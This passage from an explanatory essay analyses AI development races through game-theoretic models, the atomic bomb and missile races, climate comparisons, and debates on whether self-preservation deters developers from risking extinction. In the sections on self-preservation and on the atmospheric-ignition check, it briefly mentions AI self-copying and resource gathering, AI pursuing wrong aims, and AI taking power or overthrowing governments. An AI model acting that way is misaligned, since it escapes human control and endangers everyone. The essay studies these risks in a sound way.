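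s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses as much safety as it can have without losing the race, which is Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is above 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but its payoff would then be about 0.2, the same as if it let the leader win. If the lead is still 0.2 but enmity rises to 1, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can choose complete safety. Because a disaster also ruins the team that causes it, teams in this model take risks only when they mind who wins.

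When μ is 1, complete safety sets a team back in the race by as much as the difference between the best and the worst possible ability. The model's formulas then give the following chances of disaster, averaged over all possible abilities.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
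| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams and a larger number of teams both raise the risk here. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information about the teams' abilities does too. A team that knows nothing about its position may already be well ahead, in which case cutting safety would only add danger. When each team knows its own ability, weak teams cut safety to improve their chances of winning. When all abilities are public, close rivals know that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

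The danger falls if ability matters more. With μ at 2, the three figures for two teams with an enmity of 1 drop to 0%, 33% and 42%, and public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge. When μ is high and each team knows only its own ability, extra teams can also reduce the danger, because a weak and reckless team rarely beats many rivals.

The percentages depend entirely on the scale chosen for ability and safety, so they are not a forecast for AI. The model also leaves out much that matters in a real race. Teams choose once and cannot respond to one another, the highest score always wins, and the model ignores everyone outside the teams. Each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit. A commenter in the online discussion *AI arms race* objected that an AI has to be safe in some respects to work in the real world. A coding assistant that ignores instructions, for instance,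 is hard to sell. This gives developers a reason to prevent everyday failures, but less reason to prevent a rare catastrophe that customers would not notice in advance.

### When safety and speed are not simple substitutes

How much a racer gains by cutting corners depends partly on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker of two states win sometimes. If their scores, ability minus safety, are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability:

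exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. When m is low, luck matters more and a reckless state gains little, so both states stay careful. In one version of the model, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of abilities is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above 6. Below that, the benefit of learning that a rival is far ahead or far behind outweighs the danger of learning that it is close.

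How careful rivals are also depends on how much safety reduces performance. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), rivals of similar ability remain careful if the reduction is small. If it is large, which the paper describes as more likely, subsidies that help a weaker company catch up will make both companies less careful.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states that can either use a new technology now or wait until they understand it better, reaches a different conclusion about close races. If the two states are very hostile and the weaker one is not too far behind, the weaker one gambles, and the danger falls when it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this some support. Players who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to what their opponent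 had just done. This is evidence about how people respond to pressure in a game, but a company's board has more time to think and more to lose.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that making a technology safer does not always lower the risk of disaster. Suppose a government chooses to use a new weapon cautiously, with a 5% chance of disaster, rather than aggressively, with a 30% chance of disaster but a better chance of winning. If research then lowers the risk of aggressive use to 15%, the government may switch to aggressive use, raising the risk of disaster from 5% to 15%.

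Some safety work needs time more than money. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fast development leaves too little time for caution or for society to adapt, and that when one country races, its opponent becomes more likely to race too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race between the United States and China would encourage secrecy and make it much harder for them to cooperate on safety research.

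*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at its own fixed rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, so a pause lets safety catch up. Whether the firms pause depends partly on how great the danger is. The firms find it harder to hold back if each can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

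Fudenberg and Koh's result is nearly the opposite of the warning about information in *Racing to the Precipice*. The teams in that paper choose only once, so they can learn only how close the race is, whereas each of Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down when it sees the other slow down. AI companies release new systems several times a year and watch one another closely, which is more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, so openness probably does more good than the older result suggests.

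Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model of three companies to separate the danger that comes from competing to be first from the danger that comes from bearing only a share of the loss. Each company counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds for all three, and each gains by arriving first. In Gan's scenario, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. The rule that best served the companies' joint interest would extend this to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%.

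Removing the contest for first place, while each company still bears its small share of the loss, closes over 90% of the gap between those two risks. If the small share is removed first, the contest accounts for less of the gap. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65%, or 44% when Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

These results follow partly from how Gan sets up the model. Gan assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into making AI more capable, then sets the strength of competition to match that choice. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model is useful mainly for showing that competing for rank and bearing only a small share of the loss worsen each other's effects. A company that counts only a third of the danger is more willing to accept that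 danger for a better chance of winning.

### The atomic bomb

In 1939 and 1940 nobody knew whether an atomic bomb was practical. Estimates of the uranium-235 it would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were confident that a bomb would work. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a rise in decisiveness, because extra effort could now produce a real lead. Spending on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, reached 0.4% of GDP by 1944.

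In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and he privately urged the government to delay for more calculations. The calculations showed this was very unlikely, but Teller and his colleagues kept worrying until after the first test, in July 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the preference for speed over delay partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support research on the bomb, later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

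Fear of a German bomb explains why the Manhattan Project began and moved so fast, but not why it tested a bomb two months after Germany surrendered. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up on a bomb, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The war with Japan continued, and by then the project had thousands of staff and a great deal of money. A race can therefore start work that continues after the rival has dropped out.

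The United States overestimated its rival again in the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. It emerged in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had 40. The United States kept building them anyway and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

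Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race to show the danger of a country believing it is behind when abilities are secret. They contrast it with South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking a race, and with the public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik, which the United States answered with its own satellite four months later. They chose these cases to fit their model, so the cases illustrate the model but do not test it. Khrushchev's boast was also public, so the missile race depended on a false claim as much as on secrecy.

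Countries kept their nuclear weapons long after the first race ended. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026, *European Journal of International Relations*) traces this partly to early disagreement about the danger. Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, and some for a world government, but others doubted that the bomb threatened all humanity. President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered giving up the bomb. By the time most people accepted the danger, armies and alliances depended on nuclear weapons, and getting rid of them had become expensive and difficult. Scholars of technology call this problem the Collingridge dilemma.

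However, agreement about the danger might not have been enough. Two governments that both feared nuclear war would still each have worried that the other might secretly keep a few bombs. A country that had disarmed would then have been at the other's mercy.

The article also argues that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but would make any that did occur far worse. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1% a year, a leader who serves for eight years faces a total risk of about 8%, while the risk over a century is about 63%. Each generation can find this trade-off worthwhile, because it gets most of the benefit and leaves much of the expected harm to other countries and later generations. But if the weapons have prevented a third world war, countries without them have benefited too, so the gain is less private than the argument about private gain and shared loss requires.

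### Technology and carbon compared

| | Carbon emissions | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Nearly every country, and billions of people | Nine armed states | A handful of leading companies, with others behind them |
| Gain | Mostly absolute: cheap energy | Mostly relative: strength against rivals | Both: useful products and a lead over rivals |
| Harm | Gradual, with possible tipping points | Sudden | Possibly either |
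| Chance to learn from early damage | Good, over decades | Limited: two bombings, then tests and false alarms | Good for small failures, doubtful for the largest |
| Verification | Fairly easy, from fuel records and satellites | Easy for tests, hard for stored warheads | Easier for large data centres than for the work inside them |
| Reversibility | Very slow: much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries | States can dismantle weapons but not forget how to build them | Companies can stop training a model but cannot recall one they have published |

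The chance to learn affects how the other problems develop. Climate scientists can measure warming while it is still moderate, and farmers and insurers notice losses long before the worst happens. With a technology that might cause a sudden catastrophe, the main evidence about its safety may for a long time be that nothing has gone wrong.

Pitsuwan (2022), in *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk*, models how people learn whether a technology is dangerous by using it. Each generation decides whether to use a technology that benefits only that generation. The technology is either harmless or has a fixed chance of causing a catastrophe each time, so every use without a catastrophe makes people more confident that it is harmless. Suppose they start by thinking that the technology is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and that a dangerous one would cause a catastrophe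 in a fifth of uses. After ten uses without a catastrophe, they should put the chance that it is dangerous at about 10%.

A good safety record is a sound basis for expecting future safety if the technology stays the same. A coal-fired power station affects the air in much the same way in its thirtieth year as in its first. AI companies, however, keep replacing their systems with more capable ones, so a good record with one system is weaker evidence about the next.

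Pitsuwan also finds that selfish generations may experiment too little. A safe trial encourages the next generation to take risks too, and the present generation will still be alive to suffer if those risks go wrong. But a company in a race has less reason to hold back, because its rival may run the experiment anyway.

Some of the contrasts in the table are smaller than they look. *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, a short essay on a personal blog, points out that both debates centre on a point of no return, either runaway improvement of AI or climate tipping points, and suggests that the main obstacle in both is a lack of political will. It quotes Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, as saying that about 40 fairly easy measures would probably remove much of the danger that AI systems pursue the wrong aims. If that is right, safety may slow companies down less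 than it does in models of a race. This is one researcher's view, though, and even easy measures take time that a company in a race may not want to give up.

### Whether cooperation gets easier with time

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), another essay on a personal blog, claims that cooperation gets easier over the years on climate but not on AI. According to the essay, climate change starts as a prisoner's dilemma. As damage builds up and countries deal with one another repeatedly, it becomes an assurance game, in which joint restraint is the best outcome for each country. AI stays a prisoner's dilemma because the prize for racing alone doesn't shrink, the first to finish may gain a permanent lead, and outsiders can't easily see how dangerous a company's work has become.

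The essay offers no data for its claim about climate, and the record gives it little support. Emissions reached a new high in 2025, 33 years after governments signed the first climate treaty. Greater damage also doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to free ride. If worse damage doubled each country's gain from emissions cuts in the example based on Barrett's treaty model, a country acting alone would cut two units instead of one. But a stable treaty would still have only three members, because each member would save more by leaving as well as gain more by staying. Clean energy has become easier to choose mainly because it has become cheaper, without any change in the game between countries.

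The essay's claim about AI is also open to doubt, partly because so few companies lead the field. In the same treaty example, three countries can reach full cooperation, while a stable treaty among a hundred achieves about a thousandth of the possible gain. Gan's model assumes three leading companies, and only six, including the chip maker Nvidia, signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026. Unlike the billions of people who drive cars and heat homes, six companies can meet in one room and watch one another, and most of them answer to a single government.

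Competing for relative gain also makes restraint easier if every serious rival takes part, because companies that slow down together keep their places and so avoid most of the disadvantage of taking care in a race. Companies can also respond to one another's releases, so the race need not be a single round. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a future race can give firms a reason to hold back now.

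The essay itself also objects that the prize for racing while others hold back is worth having only if the winner can control what it builds, and that racing makes control less likely. If companies came to believe this, AI too would look more like an assurance game, but that depends on their beliefs about the danger to themselves.

Nuclear weapons are a partial precedent for cooperation that improves with time. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and the world's stock of warheads has since fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. The essay argues that AI lacks the conditions that made this possible. A country that has lost an AI race may be unable to retaliate, inspectors cannot detect a training run as easily as a nuclear test, and there may be only a few years in which to negotiate. The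 shortage of time is the hardest of these objections to answer, because the first test ban came 18 years after the first bomb, whereas the whole of Gan's race lasts 18 months.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, goes further and rates AI as orders of magnitude harder to coordinate than climate change or nuclear weapons. This preliminary paper lists low barriers to entry and the impossibility of verification among its reasons. But a handful of companies are ahead of everyone else, which suggests that the barriers are not so low, and large data centres are hard to hide, so some verification may be possible. Dasdan also cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks about such weapons. But countries already at war have much less to gain from restraint than companies in peacetime.

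The advantage of having so few leaders may be temporary. Computing power gets cheaper and methods spread, so companies now behind may be able to build equally dangerous systems in a few years. In Gan's model, each company races harder as the number of companies grows. An agreement among the leaders would therefore be easiest to reach early. But that is also when people disagree most about whether the danger is real, as they did about the atomic bomb in 1945.

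## Whether people who would die in a disaster avoid causing it

The directors of a coal company can live far from the damage their power stations do. The people who build a dangerous AI system could not escape an extinction it caused, and neither could their children, investors or rivals. On one view, this gives developers enough reason to be careful, even without a tax or treaty.

### The case for relying on self-preservation

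Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, defended this view on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. He disagreed with *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025), which describes the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a coordination problem in which everyone might privately think the race mad but nobody wants to be the one who slows down. Barnett argued that an unsafe system that destroys the world would also kill the engineers and investors behind it, so they could not push the harm onto outsiders as a factory pushes its waste into a river. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws a similar contrast between a harm that falls wholly on third parties and a danger that all competitors share.

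Barnett added that the main benefits of AI, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, reach far beyond the company that finishes first. The leading companies also have billions of dollars in shares that a catastrophe would make worthless. Each company, weighing only its own interests, therefore already takes into account much of what matters to society.

Barnett thinks companies appear to race because they disagree about the facts. Some expect more growth or less danger from AI than others do, and each picks the pace that looks best on its own forecast. In another comment on the forum, he wrote that a tax on AI development might make sense if AI imposed a large external cost that its benefits to others did not outweigh. But if the problem is that nobody can foresee what AI will do over the coming decades, so that developers may act unwisely out of ignorance, he thinks the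 better remedy is research into its likely effects.

This objection applies only to disasters that developers cannot escape. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, which harms those people but not the company. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, the experts judged the public the most vulnerable group but, for most risks, gave developers and governance bodies the main responsibility for prevention. A pandemic that began with the misuse of an AI system could kill hundreds of millions of people and spare nearly everyone who built the system. Barnett's argument is strongest for extinction, which would kill the developers too.

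### When private and social choices agree

An actor weighs its own share of the gain against its own share of the expected loss, so its choice is guaranteed to be best for the world only if the two shares are equal. If its share of the loss is a tenth of its share of the gain, it will accept ten times as much expected harm for a given benefit as the world should.

Barnett rests his case on another of Charles Jones's models. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who decides how long to run a powerful AI system that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. Leaving out a discount factor that cancels, the planner keeps the system running as long as:

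N × risk per year × value of a year of life ≤ N × extra growth per year

The value of a year of life is a multiple of a year's consumption, about six for an average American. If the system adds 10% growth a year at a 1% risk of extinction, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so the planner continues. At a 2% risk the expected loss rises to 12%, and the planner stops. The number of people, N, drops out of the comparison because everyone gets the same growth and faces the same risk. This assumption of equal shares is reasonable for a planner who serves everybody, but the model can't be used to determine whether the shares are equal for a company.

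An invented example shows how much smaller a person's own expected loss can be than the world's. Suppose a person values their own life at $10 million, meaning they would accept a 0.1% chance of death for anything over $10,000. A project that adds 0.1% to the risk of extinction then costs this person $10,000 in expectation. If the lives of all eight billion people are valued at only $1 million each, the expected cost to the world is $8 trillion. Even though the person would die in the catastrophe, they bear only about one part in 800 million of the total cost. For a selfish choice to match the best choice for the world, the world would have to gain about $800 million for every dollar the person made.

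The price of $10,000 makes sense only for small risks. Few people would accept a 50% chance of death for $5 million, even though that implies the same valuation. Self-preservation therefore deters people from large, obvious gambles but much less from small ones, and a small risk to eight billion people is still a very large expected loss.

A little concern for others greatly raises the payment the person would want. If they valued each stranger's life at $10,000, a thousandth of their own, they would want about $80 billion to accept the same 0.1% risk, more than almost any project could pay them. But people's concern for strangers seldom grows in proportion to the number of lives at stake. Someone who would give $10,000 to save one stranger will probably not give $10 million to save a thousand.

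### How much of the benefit innovators keep

The share of the gain matters as much as the share of the loss, and innovators usually keep little of the value they create. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* summarises a 2004 study by the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that American innovators since the Second World War had captured about 2.2% of the total surplus from their innovations. Their share starts at about 7% and declines over time.

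AI seems to follow this pattern. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), estimated that Americans got $97 billion of value from generative AI in 2024 beyond what they paid for it. Four leading companies earned about $7 billion from it in the United States that year. The researchers base such estimates on asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI tools for a month. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of $124.50 in March 2026, which implies about $172 billion a year for 115 million users. The median was only $11.40, so a minority of users accounts for most of the total. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that individual valuations fell slightly by July.

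An innovator who pays the whole cost of a project but keeps only a small part of the benefit may do too little. Suppose a project would cost a company $10 billion and produce $150 billion in benefits, of which the company would keep 5%. The company would receive only $7.5 billion, so it turns down a project that would have left the world $140 billion better off.

Now suppose the benefit is $1 trillion. The company receives $50 billion of this and makes a profit of $40 billion. If each life is valued at $1 million, the project is bad for the world if it raises the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 8,000. If it adds a 1% chance, the expected loss to the world is $80 trillion. The company's 10,000 owners and employees, who value their own lives at $10 million each, together lose only $1 billion in expectation, so the project goes ahead.

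The net bias therefore depends on the project, and the same company can build too few safe products and too many dangerous ones. Keeping only a small share of the benefit makes it less willing to start any project, but does little to make it respond to the size of the danger. If courts made the company pay for all the harm its products did while it kept 5% of the benefit, it would be much too cautious. But nobody can sue after an extinction, and 10,000 people bear only about one part in 800,000 of the deaths. Even if the company kept only Nordhaus's 2.2% of the benefit, that would be about 18,000 times their share of the deaths.

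Averages like Nordhaus's also understate what a company gains by hurrying. Suppose a rival would soon release a similar product, worth $120 billion a year to users. A company that releases its own a month earlier gives the public an extra $10 billion in value. But if that head start raises its chance of winning a $100 billion market by 20 percentage points, its expected gain is $20 billion, mostly at its rival's expense. The company then gains twice as much from hurrying as the world does, even though users get most of the product's value in the long run.

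### Small personal costs, and harm that may come anyway

In *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace argues that people who care about humanity's survival may still have good selfish reasons to endanger it. She imagines someone who can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or use an AI lawyer for $100. The client believes that such systems are gradually taking power away from people and is unhappy about it, but one more customer makes little difference, and $9,900 is a lot of money. The client's position is much like that of a motorist who worries about climate change.

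Grace also imagines someone with far more influence, who must decide whether to deploy the largest model yet or try to call the project off. They see a 1% chance that the model is dangerous enough to threaten humanity, and they value humanity's future highly, but at no more than ten times their own career, so the expected loss from going ahead is at most a tenth of a career. If calling off the project meant losing half a career, only someone who valued humanity's future at more than 50 careers would do it.

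Delay further reduces people's personal stake in avoiding a disaster. Grace expects that in many scenarios the catastrophe would come decades after the decisions that caused it. A 60-year-old executive who takes a risk that could cause a disaster in 30 years may die of other causes before then. Grace also observes that people rarely give much of their money to poorer people who would benefit more from it, so one should not expect them to give up much for strangers in the future.

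The harm may also occur whatever one person does. The risk that matters to a selfish actor is how much their own choice raises the total chance of catastrophe, given what others will do. Suppose a rival is about to launch a system with a 10% chance of causing extinction, and the world will get only one such system. A company that launches an equally dangerous system first adds nothing to the risk, and the same reasoning applies to its rival.

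Grace's cases are invented and don't show how often real people face such choices. She concludes only that knowing a system threatens everyone will not reliably remove the incentive to use it. That is enough to rebut the claim that self-preservation makes developers safe, though it could still make them safer.

### Shulman's increments and Barnett's rejoinder

Carl Shulman answered Barnett in the discussion under Sharpe's essay by describing how an AI company's leader might reason. Extinction would kill the leader whoever caused it, and the leader thinks rivals are at least as dangerous. But only a company that moves fast will get the profits, or a say in how powerful AI is used, so the leader decides that a little more risk is worth taking. That makes the world more dangerous for a rival, who can reason the same way.

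Suppose two companies start with systems that carry a 4% risk of extinction, and each is willing to add two percentage points to overtake the other. After eight such moves, the risk is 20% and neither company has gained a lasting lead. If a decision-maker values their own life at $10 million, the added risk of death from each move costs them the equivalent of only about $200,000. Shulman added that the least worried company raises the starting point for everyone else, which is similar to the unilateralist's curse.

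Risks can add up when actors take them repeatedly, as well as when several rivals each take them. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction for the sake of AI's benefits. If every company accepted a 2% risk separately for each new model, the combined chance of extinction would pass 50% after 35 releases.

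Barnett replied that Shulman had described unusual people. Elon Musk may fear what a rival would do with great power, but Barnett sees Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as ordinary chief executives who want market share and profit. Even without rivalry, he argued, people would want AI for long life and wealth. This is a fair criticism of explanations that depend on a struggle for world domination. It is weaker support for the claim that self-preservation makes people avoid causing disasters, because the directors of a coal company also want only profit, and their company still contributes to climate change.

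Barnett then conceded part of Shulman's case. He agreed that a slight lead can make the difference between enormous profits and bankruptcy, that companies may take more risk because of it, and that AI would probably develop more slowly without competition. But he still doubted that the best pace for society was much slower than the actual one, partly because other forces already hold AI back. For example, a politician who restricts chip exports gets credit at home but imposes an external cost on people worldwide, who wait longer for new medicines. Whether such costs offset the pressure to hurry depends on the size of both effects, and Barnett estimated neither. He suggested testing his view by checking whether companies lobby for a slowdown that would bind them all.

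Shulman puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 10% or more but does not want a permanent ban. He thinks most company leaders who expect to build AGI would like a year or two for safety testing when they get close, if competition allowed it. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the benefits of such a delay outweigh its drawbacks.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 124 million over two years. If a successful AI system would immediately prevent all those deaths, then by a rough calculation a two-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than about 1.6 percentage points to save more lives than it lost. That assumption favors moving quickly, since no medicine reaches everyone on the day it is invented. People who think a delay would lower the risk by much less than 1.6 points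 can reasonably side with Barnett.

Shulman sees more hope in the self-interest of governments. He wrote in the discussion of Sharpe's essay that the American and Chinese governments have the power to stop their own companies from building AI that would overthrow them. They would first need to believe in the danger, and would need to be much surer of it to hold back while a foreign rival continued.

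### Whether people judge the danger correctly

Self-preservation makes people careful only if they know what might kill them. Barnett treats ignorance and diverging incentives as alternative explanations, but incentives can also cause ignorance. If an employee's work adds 0.001% to the risk of extinction, the personal cost to them is about $100, again valuing their own life at $10 million. They have little reason to spend months finding out whether the true figure is $100 or nothing, particularly if the answer might mean giving up a very large salary.

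Voters have even less reason to be right about AI, because a single vote hardly ever changes the result, and a voter who is wrong may enjoy holding a view that friends share. The economist Bryan Caplan calls this rational irrationality. The research Barnett recommends would therefore help less than one might hope, because many of the people who need it have little reason to read it.

The heads of the leading AI companies are a different case, since their decisions can matter a great deal and they have heard the warnings. Häggström points out that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. Häggström's reasons for why they carry on include market pressure, a belief that others would build the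 technology anyway, and confidence in their own ability to handle it.

Another reason he gives is that each company thinks humanity will be safer if it is the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. DeepMind's founders set it up to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI grew partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and later xAI distrusted OpenAI. At most one of these companies can be the safest, so several are probably overrating themselves.

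Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, also think that explanations based on incentives go too far. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that these explanations contain a "grain of truth". Musk, for example, said in 2025 that he had come to think AI would happen with or without him, and that he preferred to take part. But Yudkowsky and Soares suspect it matters more that people are ordinarily optimistic, don't feel what they claim to believe, and get used to risk. AI researchers casually discuss chances of 10% or more of killing everyone, while engineers generally design bridges to have less than a one in 100,000 chance of serious failure over 50 years.

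They also point to a selection effect. In their experience, the people who took the danger most seriously in 2015 did not start AI companies. Nordhaus's work suggests something similar may happen among innovators generally. Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004) notes that he mentioned excessive optimism as a possible reason innovators work for such a small part of the value they create.

Many inventors have misjudged a danger to themselves. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Thomas Midgley, who insisted that leaded petrol was safe, gave himself lead poisoning. Valier bore most of the danger of his experiments himself, so his death can't be explained by the loss falling mostly on others. But Yudkowsky and Soares picked these examples to make their point, and the many inventors who took care and lived are less memorable. They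 also admit that their account of what AI executives really think is guesswork.

Yudkowsky and Soares's footnote about anaesthetists is better evidence that research alone may not be enough. For more than two decades from the 1950s, anaesthesia killed between one and ten patients in every 10,000. Doctors studied these deaths extensively, but the rate stayed roughly the same until the profession adopted simple monitoring standards in the 1980s, after which it fell about a hundredfold. Yudkowsky and Soares quote a suggestion that anaesthetists had grown used to a rate that looked good by the standards of medicine. Since the risk fell on patients rather than anaesthetists, the case fits the argument about private gain and shared loss just as well.

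### Checking whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Physicists on the Manhattan Project investigated a danger to everyone, themselves included. Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Häggström relates that most of the physicists thought this very unlikely, but three of them, including Teller, looked into it more closely because so much was at stake.

Their report confirmed that ignition was very unlikely, but its last sentence called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The project tested the bomb anyway. The report is dated 1946, the year after the test, so it does not prove exactly what the project's leaders had read beforehand, though the calculations had begun in 1942.

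This case supports part of Barnett's view. Nobody had to tax or threaten the physicists to make them check, and they had no commercial stake in a reassuring answer. But the check took up only some physicists' time while everyone else kept building the bomb. The project did not take the far more disruptive step of postponing the test until further work had settled every doubt. Fear for their own lives may therefore lead people to check for a danger without making them willing to delay a project until they are sure it is safe.

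Häggström compares this with the report OpenAI published when it released its GPT-4 model in 2023. In it, OpenAI judged the model "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and called for further research. The physicists could calculate from known laws of physics how fast burning nitrogen would lose heat, but AI developers have no comparable theory to predict what a new model will do.

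### Hopes of a longer life

Even someone who judges the danger correctly may want to take the risk in order to live longer. Jones's paper, which appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, includes a second model in which AI brings a single chance δ that everyone dies at once. If they survive, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. The planner uses the AI system if:

(1 − δ) × well-being with AI > well-being without it

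The highest acceptable δ depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, but when γ is 2 or 3, the total that consumption can add is limited. Jones also considers an AI system that cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

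| γ | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer life makes such a difference because the gain and the loss are then both in years of life, which, unlike extra consumption, keep their value as people get richer. In Jones's model, richer people should be less willing than poorer ones to risk their lives for more consumption, so billionaires should be cautious. In a 2025 talk, Jones wondered whether entrepreneurs are simply not very averse to risk. Another possibility is that they want longer lives, which their money can't yet buy. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is below the cut-offs in the last column, so a person could sincerely believe it and still choose to go ahead. Jones leaves out the option of waiting until the system is safer.

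Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. He supposes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. If x is the chance that launching it kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. That figure is based only on average life expectancy, and Bostrom's later models allow for discounting and for the possibility that extra centuries are worth less than the first few decades. If people discount future years at 3% and face a constant yearly chance of death, the cut-off falls to about 44%. If AI would add only 20 years to each life, the cut-off without discounting would be 33% for someone with 40 years left, 50% for someone with 20 years left, and 21% for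 a child with 75 years left.

If everyone gets the extra years, longer life is a shared gain, unlike a company's profit. Everyone alive shares the chance of longer life as well as the danger, which nearly meets the equal-shares condition. Barnett relies on this in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), which defends faster development mainly for its medical and economic benefits to billions of people alive today.

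But the old and the young have different interests in when AI is launched. Suppose that waiting ten years would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 5%, and that people care only about living to see the new medicine. An 80-year-old with a 5% yearly chance of dying has an 80% chance of getting it if AI is launched now, but only a 57% chance after ten years. For a 30-year-old with a 0.1% yearly chance of dying, waiting raises the chance from 80% to 94%. In most of Bostrom's cases the best delay for the average person is a few years or less, but the head of a company or a government may be much older than average. Age does not determine people's opinions, though. Häggström was 58 when he replied to Bostrom in *Full speed ahead* and called the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

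Bostrom deliberately counts only people now alive in these calculations. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept greater risks than would be rational for humanity, and that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always make the world safer. Suppose a company's owners would accept a 25% risk of disaster for a chance at longer life, while the limit for humanity, counting later generations, is 5%. The owners would hold back at a risk of 30% but deploy AGI if safety research lowered the risk to 20%, which is still above humanity's limit.

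## Whether a larger shared catastrophe stops a race

People have some reason to avoid causing a disaster that would kill them, but three recent models of a race to build AGI give seemingly conflicting results on whether the prospect of a worse disaster makes rivals hold back. In two, a large enough danger makes it possible for rivals to hold back together, while in the third the size of the danger makes no difference. The results differ mostly because the first two models allow that a rival might hold back, while the third assumes it will go ahead whatever happens.

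### Choosing how fast to go

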